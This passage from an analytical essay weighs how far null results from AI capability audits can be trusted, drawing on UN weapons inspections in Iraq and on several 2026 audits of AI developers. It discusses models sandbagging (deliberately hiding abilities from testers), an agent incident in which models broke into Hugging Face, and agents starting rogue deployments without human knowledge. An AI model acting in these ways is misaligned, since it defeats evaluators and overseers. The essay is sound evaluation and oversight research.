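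Researchers may eventually be able to recover hidden abilities without demonstrations. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes replacing the internal signal that carries the intention to sandbag with its value from honest behaviour. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The three models were small and researchers had deliberately made them sandbag, so the method still needs to be tested on a frontier model.

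### How far to mark down a null result

Let h be the probability that a model with the dangerous ability would hide it on a particular test and escape detection. If the test's sensitivity is s for a cooperative model, its real sensitivity is s(1 − h). The table shows the effect on the earlier example, with a 20% prior and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Chance of undetected hiding (h) | After a null, s = 95% | After a null, s = 60% |
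|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 4% | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 15.6% |

Sandbagging weakens a null result most when the test is otherwise excellent. A 10% chance that a capable model hides its ability nearly triples the risk remaining after the better test, but adds little after the weaker one, which already misses many capable models. For most current evaluations, poor elicitation is probably a larger problem than sandbagging.

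No experiment measures h, so any figure is a judgment. The value of h is the chance that a capable model would try to hide its ability, multiplied by the chance that it would succeed. For the leading models of late 2026, the chance of trying should be low, because unprompted sandbagging has appeared mainly in artificial situations. The chance of success should be high unless testers have trained the model on the task, given OpenAI's result with Astra and the blue team's failure with Cedar. If these chances are 5% and 80%, h is 4%. A range of 1% to 10% seems reasonable for a model whose developer is honest.

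For weaker models that show little sign of strategic reasoning, h can be close to zero. It should also be low for trials like the 2025 laboratory study, where the models answered beginners' questions over several weeks and had less reason to suspect a test. But if testers have good reason to think that a developer has trained a model to deceive them, and they can't train it themselves, 50% is not excessive. The value of h should also rise with the capability being tested. A model able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist would probably be better at hiding than today's models, so their good record is only a partial guide to how it would behave.

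Training the model on the task reduces h, but repeating the same test doesn't. If testers have good demonstrations to train on and the score still hardly moves, the chance of successful hiding might fall from 80% to 20%, which would lower h to 1%. Testers should first show that their training recovers the ability in a copy of the same model that was deliberately locked.

A developer could also repeat the auditing game on its own model, with locked and benign copies and a blue team that doesn't know which is which. If the team caught 29 out of 29 independently made sandbagging models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be just under 10%. The benign copies would show how often the team raised false alarms. The game would still test only whether the team can detect the kinds of sandbagging the red team thought to create, so the developer would learn more by using several red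 teams with different methods.

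## What did weapons inspectors report in Iraq, and were they right?

The blue team in the auditing game could learn afterwards which models had been sandbagging. We can check more than a decade of weapons inspectors' findings in Iraq almost as directly, because a large American-led team searched the country again after the 2003 invasion.

### A false null before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It inspected Iraq routinely in the 1980s and raised no alarm. During those years Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. It favoured electromagnetic separation, but it also worked on laser enrichment, and from 1987 a dedicated group developed gas centrifuges. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors with much wider powers seized Iraqi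 documents.

Routine inspectors had been checking the nuclear material that Iraq declared. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who took part in the later inspections in Iraq, describes this as the IAEA's usual mission and the hunt for a hidden weapons programme as far beyond it. In theory the IAEA could also demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it has almost never done so. The two exceptions Kelley lists were in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

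A clean result at the declared sites was about equally likely whether or not Iraq had a secret programme elsewhere, so it was very weak evidence about whether one existed (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The inspectors may have been right about everything they checked, and the mistake was to apply their finding to the whole country.

### What inspectors found from 1991 to 1998

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The UN Security Council assigned nuclear disarmament to the IAEA and the rest to a new commission, UNSCOM. By the end of 1992 the IAEA had destroyed, removed or disabled most of the equipment and buildings that Iraq could have used to make nuclear weapons, and by early 1994 it had taken the weapons-grade material out of the country. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of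 large quantities of chemical weapons.

These were real achievements, but they are weak evidence that UNSCOM could find hidden weapons. Iraq itself had declared almost all the weapons that UNSCOM destroyed, and UNSCOM's later work dealt almost entirely with production equipment and facilities, according to *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003). Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, headed UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

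The biological programme was the main thing Iraq managed to hide. Iraq denied it for four years, until UNSCOM uncovered it in 1995. Mathews (2004), in *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham*, credits "painstaking detective work". UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* likewise concludes that UNSCOM had gathered enough evidence to force Iraq to admit parts of the programme.

A much larger correction followed in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's military industries. Iraq then handed over many documents, which proved that it had been deceiving the inspectors. The next year UNSCOM destroyed large facilities for producing biological weapons.

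The defection also made later negative findings harder to believe. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, along with the records, so by 1995 its claim to have no weapons left was largely true. But the new documents "destroyed the international community's confidence" in such claims, according to the post-war search team, quoted in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (Kerr, 2004).

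By the end of 1998 the IAEA was confident that it had not missed any significant part of Iraq's nuclear programme. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, recalled in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the agency had not claimed absolute certainty but had seen no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb. This null result was correct. UNSCOM, by contrast, left a long list of unresolved questions, and neither claimed that chemical and biological weapons remained nor ruled this out.

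The UN withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, and they did not return for nearly four years. The IAEA studied satellite images in the meantime but drew no conclusion about whether Iraq was complying. Because there were no inspections, the lack of findings from those years was not a null result, just as an AI evaluation that is never run doesn't produce one. Iraq used the time to develop missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

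### Three reports to the Security Council

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and continued until 17 March 2003, two days before the invasion. Blix and ElBaradei reported to the Security Council three times in the last two months. The table gives the running totals they reported and the final counts. UNMOVIC's final counts come from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

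| Date in 2003 | UNMOVIC inspections | UNMOVIC sites | IAEA inspections | IAEA sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | about 300 | over 230 | 139 | about 106 |
| 14 February | over 400 | over 300 | 177 | 125 |
| 7 March | no total given | no total given | 218 | 141 |
| Final | 731 | 411 | 237 | about 148 |

In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) told the Council on 27 January that Iraq was giving inspectors prompt access but not the evidence they needed. One Iraqi document implied that the air force had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the war with Iran than Iraq had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Blix also reported signs that Iraq had done more work on the nerve agent VX than it admitted, and "strong indications" that it had made more anthrax than it declared and kept some after it had supposedly been destroyed.

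Inspectors had found several empty chemical rocket warheads in a fairly new bunker. Blix thought that Iraq might have overlooked them, as it claimed, or that they might be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". UNMOVIC did not assume either that Iraq possessed banned weapons or that it had none. Blix had led the IAEA when it missed Iraq's enrichment work, which may help explain his caution.

ElBaradei was more definite the same day. He said the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and expected to be able to give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had none.

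In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that UNMOVIC had still found no banned chemical or biological weapons apart from a small number of empty munitions. Inspectors had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the missing chemical agent existed, but he did not rule it out.

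He also reported a positive finding. Iraq had tested its Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 kilometres, and a panel of outside experts agreed unanimously that it could exceed the 150-kilometre limit. But this finding is weak evidence of how well the inspectors could search, because Iraq had declared the missile and supplied the data.

In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), ElBaradei again reported no evidence of banned nuclear activity, but listed several open issues. The most important was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq claimed it wanted them for rockets, but they might also have been suitable for building centrifuges.

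Blix (2003) reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that Iraq had begun destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles and had destroyed 34 by 7 March. Intelligence agencies had claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks and hiding production underground. Inspectors looked for both, in some places with ground-penetrating radar, and found neither. Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months, even if Iraq cooperated actively.

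ElBaradei had largely resolved the issue of the tubes. He explained in the 7 March update to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that investigators had studied the rocket designs, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings. Iraq had aroused suspicion by wanting the tubes made to very precise dimensions. The investigators learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that several committees had later changed them while trying to rescue a failing project. A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

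The IAEA also examined documents describing a uranium sale by Niger to Iraq. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were not authentic. ElBaradei now reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme.

The IAEA's finding became firmer over these six weeks because its investigators tested the main reasons for suspicion and ruled them out one by one. UNMOVIC could not do the same for chemical and biological weapons. Iraq suggested measuring the anthrax and VX ingredients that it had poured into the ground in 1991, but Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still work out the quantities. In June, Blix told the Council that the long list of missing items had not shrunk.

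### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), which summarizes the group's findings, reports that the group had more than 1,200 British and American experts. The group could also question captured officials, including Saddam Hussein. The table compares the group's main findings with what the inspectors had reported.

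| Inspectors' position in early 2003 | Iraq Survey Group's finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No chemical or biological stockpile found | Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the early 1990s | Correct |
| No evidence of a revived nuclear programme | No concerted effort to restart it after 1991 | Correct |
| Aluminium tubes probably for rockets | Tubes solely for rockets | Correct |
| No mobile biological weapons factories found | No evidence that any existed | Correct |
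| Al Samoud 2 exceeds the permitted range | The only type of banned missile that Iraq produced | Correct |
| Unclear whether Iraq had kept Scud missiles | No evidence that it had | No verdict to score |
| Unclear whether Iraq's drones were for banned weapons | They were not | No verdict to score |

The inspectors' record was not perfect, because Iraq could still hide small projects from the UN. It had failed to declare several missile research projects and was developing three longer-range missiles, though it never produced them. In October 2003 David Kay, the first leader of the Iraq Survey Group, also reported a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological weapons research.

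The Iraq Survey Group also found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The finding that Iraq had no stockpile was still true, but it would have been wrong to say that Iraq had no chemical weapons at all. A report of a null result therefore needs to state the scale of what the search was meant to find.

Blix's suspicions about anthrax were at best partly right. Iraq claimed to have destroyed all its anthrax in the summer of 1991, but it appears to have destroyed its biological weapons over 1991 and 1992, so it may well have kept some anthrax past that summer. It had no stockpile left in 2003, however, and if Blix had concluded from the "strong indications" that Iraq still had anthrax weapons, he would have been wrong.

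The Iraq Survey Group's main finding was itself a null result. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Charles Duelfer, who led the group by then, told the US Senate in 2004 that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks but judged that none existed. The group could go wherever it liked, but Kerr notes that looters had stripped many sites, an insurgency made travel dangerous, and weapons scientists were reluctant to talk. In most ways, gathering information was harder for the group than it had been for the UN inspectors.

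Its null result is nevertheless much stronger than UNMOVIC's. The regime could no longer threaten witnesses or move weapons, and the searchers had more than a year. They also had an explanation that fitted what officials told them, which was that Saddam Hussein had given up the weapons to get sanctions lifted but stayed vague about it to deter Iran. No stockpile has turned up since.

### Being right and having grounds to be sure

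Many people concluded from this record that inspection had worked and intelligence had failed. Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in 2004 that UN inspectors had been "getting the picture in Iraq largely right" while the world's best intelligence services got it wrong. US agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and probably had as much as 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspection also cost much less. Mathews puts UNSCOM's budget at $25 million to $30 million a year, and the first year of the American search after the war at about $900 million.

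Sceptics reply that this praise exaggerates both what inspectors could have verified and how confident they were at the time. Kay wrote before the war that even the best inspectors had "almost no chance" of finding hidden weapons sites in a country the size of Iraq. In 2004 he thought continued UN monitoring would have caught any large-scale revival, including a restarted nuclear programme, but would not have stopped small-scale cheating with chemical or biological weapons.

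A simple calculation supports Kay's earlier point. Suppose Iraq had 10,000 places to hide a stockpile and had used one of them. Inspectors who visited 411 places at random would have found it about 4% of the time. UNMOVIC did much better than random selection because it used old records, satellite images and tips from intelligence agencies, but its chance of success depended on the quality of those leads. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

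Mathews objects that inspection was never mainly about going from place to place. Inspectors also interviewed scientists, traced purchases and analysed technical evidence. The IAEA's work shows how much inspection can achieve. A nuclear weapons programme needs large plants, specialised machines and trained staff, and it tends to leave radioactive traces. The IAEA visited every building that satellite images showed had been built or altered since 1998. It accounted for all the critical machine tools it had tagged in the 1990s, and learned that less than a third of the old centrifuge team still worked for the successor company.

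The IAEA had something like a positive control. According to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), its survey of Iraq's rivers detected radioactive material from permitted medical use. The survey was therefore sensitive enough to detect at least some nuclear activity, so the absence of suspicious traces was informative.

UNMOVIC had no comparable method for chemical and biological weapons, and a stock of anthrax fits in an ordinary building. Its null result should therefore have changed people's minds less than the IAEA's. Suppose someone thought in November 2002 that there was a 50% chance of a revived nuclear programme and a 50% chance of a hidden stockpile. If the IAEA had a 90% chance of detecting such a programme, its null result would lower the first probability to about 9%. If UNMOVIC had a 30% chance of finding a stockpile, its null result would lower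 the second only to about 41%. These detection rates are invented, but the IAEA's was surely much higher than UNMOVIC's.

Both null results turned out to be true, so we can't tell from the outcome which had better support at the time. The intelligence agencies asserted that Iraq had weapons, while Blix said that UNMOVIC had found none and could not tell whether any existed, which is not the opposite claim. He was right to be unsure, given what he knew, but this is a more modest success than correctly reporting that Iraq had disarmed.

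Even the IAEA had not finished its work by April 2003. It said then that it had needed another two to three months to give credible assurance, and that some uncertainty would have remained even after that. It had seen no sign of work on weapon design since 1991, but was not ready to draw a definitive conclusion. It also pointed out that the forgery of the Niger documents did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Kelley writes that by 2003 the agency had been able to "thoroughly document the absence of a nuclear programme of any kind", but the agency's own wording is the better guide to what it knew at the time, because Kelley wrote with two decades of hindsight.

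The record therefore supports both Mathews's claim that inspectors were more accurate than intelligence agencies and the sceptics' claim that inspectors could not have verified everything. The IAEA was right about nuclear weapons and had strong grounds. UNMOVIC's null result on chemical and biological weapons was also correct, but it was weak evidence that Iraq had none, and Blix presented it that way.

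Inspections worked partly by stopping banned weapons work, as well as by finding it. UNMOVIC credits the monitoring system with ending some missile projects that Iraq had tried to hide in 1992 and 1993. Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told the UN that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting banned work. Mathews thinks sanctions, export controls and inspections worked together in a way that nobody yet understood. A low rate of discovery is less worrying if the risk of being caught stops a government from trying. Testing an AI model, by contrast, leaves its abilities unchanged, although the prospect of a test may influence its developer.

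### Weapons and abilities

Iraq either had a weapons stockpile in March 2003 or it didn't, regardless of what the inspectors did. An AI model's capability is less definite because it depends on how evaluators elicit it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on a hacking benchmark with one set-up and 71% with another, and both scores were accurate for their set-ups.

Iraq's ability to make new weapons is closer to what AI testers measure than its stockpile is. According to Kerr, Duelfer estimated that Iraq could have produced mustard gas within months and nerve agent in less than a year or two. The Iraq Survey Group thought it could have restarted a basic biological weapons programme within a few weeks to a few months. Iraq had no stockpile, but how close it was to having one depended on how much time and material it could get. Before the war, President Bush's officials had claimed that Iraq had weapons.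 After searchers found none, Bush emphasised Iraq's remaining ability to make them.

AI testers can repeat a search under the same conditions, which no inspector could do. When Iraq destroyed its weapons without witnesses in 1991, it also destroyed most of the evidence that could have confirmed their destruction. The IAEA could not measure how much explosive Iraq had used up in quarries, and looters had been through many of the sites by the time the Iraq Survey Group arrived. A developer that keeps a model's weights can test the same model a year later with better tools, or give copies to several teams at once.

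A developer can also repeat the auditing game on copies of its own model, which lets testers measure at least part of the sensitivity of their evaluations. Nobody could test the UN inspections this way, by hiding a known quantity of anthrax in a country like Iraq and counting how often inspectors found it, so the sensitivity of those inspections is still a matter of opinion.

Outside testers can benefit from retesting only if the developer, who controls the weights, lets them use the same model again.

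## How much access does a negative finding need?

The weapons inspectors in Iraq also depended on permission in practice. Security Council Resolution 707, of August 1991, demanded that Iraq let them enter any place, read any record and stop any vehicle, immediately and without conditions. But a few dozen unarmed inspectors can enter a guarded building only if the guards let them in, and Iraq's guards often refused.

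### What Iraq's obstruction hid

In 1991 Iraq had weapons work to hide. That June, soldiers kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah and fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed trucks leaving with equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraq held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they wouldn't give up documents they had found about its nuclear weapons programme.

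In the next long stand-off, in July 1992, inspectors spent 17 days outside the Ministry of Agriculture, where they expected to find missile records. When a team went in, it found nothing relevant. Nobody knows whether Iraq removed anything during the stand-off, but it had plenty of time to, which made the search almost worthless as evidence about whether the records had been there.

The inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1998 had the same weakness. Iraq had refused to open what it called presidential sites until Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, negotiated special terms in February. Inspectors could visit eight sites, containing more than a thousand buildings, but only with senior diplomats present. They began their visits a month later and found no banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy head, reported that Iraq had clearly emptied the sites, and that those outside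 Baghdad contained no documents or computers.

Iraq would have cleared out a palace that held weapons files, but it might also have cleared out one that held only the president's private papers. Inspectors were therefore about equally likely to find nothing whether or not a palace had held weapons files. To anyone waiting outside, a refusal in 1998 looked much like a refusal in 1991. The stockpiles were long gone by then, so Iraq was almost certainly not using the special terms for inspecting palaces to hide weapons, but those terms made a true negative impossible to confirm.

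Before 1995, the presence of government minders at interviews helped Iraq keep its biological weapons programme secret, because a scientist who described it in front of an official would have been in serious danger. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to private interviews, but many scientists still insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. Blix told the Council on 7 March 2003 that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only ten had accepted its terms. By then there was no stockpile for witnesses to reveal, though some may have kept quiet about the small undeclared projects that came to light after the war. The main effect was to make honest witnesses less credible, because a truthful statement that the weapons were gone, made while an official listened, sounded the same as a lie told under orders.

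The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Their absence hid banned work on missiles, and it also meant that nobody could confirm Iraq wasn't rebuilding its chemical and biological stockpiles.

Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. UNSCOM had been intercepting Iraqi communications, with help from American and other intelligence services, to learn how Iraq was hiding things from it. American agents had also concealed eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's own monitoring system. The intelligence they collected could help the United States find and attack Iraq's leaders, which had nothing to do with disarmament.

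The spying gave Iraq a legitimate reason to obstruct inspectors, which it had already been doing for bad reasons. It also discredited UNSCOM with governments that had supported inspections, and the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC in December 1999. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff, whereas UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. Blix insisted that intelligence agencies could give UNMOVIC information but would get none in return.

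### What auditors of AI companies get

AI developers largely decide for themselves what outsiders may see, and four audits published in 2026 show how much that access varies. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biological risks from OpenAI's flagship model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examines the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's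 research.

| Audit | Time | What auditors could use | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | The model with and without safeguards | Updated launch versions came a week before the final report |
| Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI incident | 6 days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers | OpenAI set the period and could redact |
| METR, four companies | 4-week window | Internal models with their raw reasoning, internal information | Companies could leave silently |
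| METR, Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

SecureBio had the best conditions for finding out what a model can do. OpenAI supplied several versions built on the same underlying model, including a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI also suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio had eighteen days, which is short for this much work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had even less time, under a week each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

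The investigation of the OpenAI incident had a narrow scope. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. Everything else was out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigation therefore can't support a null result on any of those subjects. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work.

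Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. The on-site visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI then invited them back twice and provided more data, and each time they substantially expanded and revised their report. If they had published after the two planned days, readers would have had a much poorer account without being able to tell that it was poorer.

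They also checked whether the final data was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from one dataset and looking in the other for the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Auditors who can't search a company's systems can often do a similar check if they get two sets of records that the company would find hard to edit consistently.

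In the four-company pilot, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The finding that they lacked the means is a null result. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each company could have dropped out without the public learning of it until it approved the use of its private information. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

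A right to leave silently distorts the overall picture of the industry more than it weakens any single published null result. Suppose ten companies join an auditing scheme that allows this, four have a serious problem, and the auditors detect it in three of the four. If those three companies leave, the public sees seven clean reports, one of which is wrong. The chance that any one clean report is wrong is one in seven, the same as if the three had stayed. But a reader who sees only clean reports will think the industry is much safer than it is.

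METR had the most time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. But it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

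Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. A second opinion would be especially useful here because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

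SecureBio has also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. In this kind of review, outside experts can examine the private data behind the developer's judgment, ask follow-up questions and publish their own conclusion without running new tests. Such a review would suit the CB-2 judgment on Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What each kind of access adds

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can see all the internals and fine-tune the model (train it further).

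Testing the public version from outside shows only what an ordinary user will get. This is enough to support a claim that the product refuses dangerous requests, but it is weak evidence about the underlying model. In one of SecureBio's tests, an AI agent tries to get past the software that companies use to screen DNA orders. Every version with full production safeguards refused every request, while the railfree version scored 69.8%. A tester with access only to the safeguarded versions would have seen no dangerous capability.

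SecureBio also tested a version with OpenAI's external filters off but the model's training against harmful requests intact. It refused 2.1% of requests, whereas OpenAI's earlier models had refused all of them under these conditions. The filters had therefore been doing almost all the blocking, which matters because a jailbreak might get past them and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

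All of this counts as black-box access under the definition above, because SecureBio only needed to read the model's answers. The label doesn't specify which safeguards were on, and that can be the most important difference between two audits. Evaluators who report a null result should therefore state which safeguards were on, whatever their level of access.

Fine-tuning makes it less likely that a null result is due to poor elicitation or sandbagging. It also shows what an attacker who stole the model could do with it.

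A made-up example, using the earlier prior of 20% and false-positive rate of 5%, shows roughly how large these effects can be. Suppose that, for a capable model, there is a 50% chance that refusals would mask the capability, a 30% chance that the test set-up would fail to bring it out, and a 4% chance that the model would hide it. If these are independent, a test of the public version has a sensitivity of 34%, and a null result lowers the probability of the capability to about 15%. Removing the safeguards raises the sensitivity to 67% and lowers the probability to about 8%. If fine-tuning then cuts the other two risks to 10% and 1%, the sensitivity is 89% and the probability is about 3%.

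Access to a model's internals can save testers many trials. If the right answer to a question is a single token, a tester with grey-box access can read the probability the model assigns to it, for example 0.1%. A tester who sees only answers would need 2,995 failures in a row to put the upper bound that low. Reading the probability doesn't work for a long laboratory plan, which has no single correct wording.

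Auditors may also be able to tell from a model's internals that it is hiding something, but so far this has been unreliable. The blue team in the auditing game had full access to the internals and still misjudged most of the models. White-box access lets auditors use better methods, but they are still limited to the methods that have been developed.

Auditors can use training records to check whether the developer trained the model to answer badly on dangerous subjects, and whether the version they tested is the one customers will get. Other internal documents can show how close a null result came to being positive. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that the speed-up was below the threshold of 2. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought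 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. This information was available to METR but not to readers of the public version.

Staff can explain what the records leave out. The nine researchers who spoke to Wijk and colleagues described how OpenAI had put the datasets together, which the investigators needed to know to judge what might be missing. METR also relied on written and spoken answers when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and both the report and the review changed as a result.

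A survey of staff is a weaker substitute than interviews, because an interviewer can ask people what they mean and why they think so. Anthropic's February 2026 finding on automated research relied heavily on a survey with 16 respondents. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, Anthropic had framed them in a particular way, and it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

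The access a negative finding needs therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Charnock and colleagues consider black-box access and minimal information suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. They suggest white-box access and comprehensive information for large jumps in capability, or when a release decision depends on the result. By that standard, a developer who relies on a null result to release a model without stronger safeguards should give auditors the highest level of access and information. None of the four audits in the table clearly reached that level.

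### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some of it would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is strongest in biology. A full record of an expert working on a catastrophic scenario with an unrestricted model could be dangerous even if the resulting plan had serious flaws, because a better-qualified reader might fix them.

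Auditors also create risks. Someone with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. Next-word probabilities can reveal features of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. An organisation that audits several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Every audit also takes time from staff who might otherwise be working on safety.

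Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. Auditors can read sensitive documents in a secure room and use temporary accounts, while the developer logs what they open. Developers can also let auditors run fine-tuning and other experiments on the company's servers without letting them copy the weights. This seems right for most tests of capability, so the need to protect a model's weights is seldom a reason to forbid the work rather than control where it happens.

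Redactions are a harder problem because the confidential information is sometimes the evidence itself. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is speeding up AI research dangerously, publishing exactly how would make the danger worse. But the same rule protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers, unlike METR, haven't seen the removed material and can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

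Anthropic has since agreed to a better compromise. In October it began giving a team of six from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, on roughly the same terms as its own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic had been able to redact anything that wasn't already public.

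### What carries over from Iraq

The inspectors' dependence on consent applies almost completely to AI audits. Iraq could block inspectors despite a binding UN resolution, and a company that volunteered for an audit can block auditors more easily. AI audits are worse in that a refusal can go unreported. When Iraq turned inspectors away, they reported it to the Security Council, and governments could take the refusal into account. If a company had left METR's pilot, there would have been no public record of it. Auditors could easily fix this by publishing a list of participants at the start.

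Suspicion of inspectors also carries over to AI audits. Iraq suspected UNSCOM of working for its enemies and was partly right. The closest equivalent for a developer is the fear that an auditor will leak its secrets to competitors. Blix's rule that information should flow only one way, to the inspectors, is a good model because an auditor can accept tips from anyone without sharing one company's private information with another.

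The public has the opposite worry, that auditors are too friendly with the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no powers that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

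This criticism of METR's authority is fair, but it does not make METR's findings worthless. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report and argued that the company may already have crossed its threshold by July, which an auditor anxious to please is unlikely to have done. The ties should still make readers more cautious about a favourable verdict than an unfavourable one. A second auditor without those ties would make a null result more credible than a longer visit by METR would.

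Surprise visits are mostly not useful for testing AI models. They helped in Iraq because moving a factory or an archive takes time, so inspectors who arrived without warning might catch it in place. A developer can swap one model for another in seconds, and it knows auditors are coming because it has to set up their access. Auditors can guard against a swap by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights when testing begins and having someone with access to the servers check it against the released model. Surprise is still useful for checking how a company behaves. Auditors working on site can ask to see that day's monitoring records without notice, and anyone can test the public product from an ordinary account.

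Physical sampling has no close equivalent for AI models either. The IAEA could look for radioactive traces in river water, which Iraq couldn't easily have cleaned up. A model's untested abilities leave no traces outside the developer's computers. Logs are the nearest equivalent, but the developer keeps them and usually decides which to hand over.

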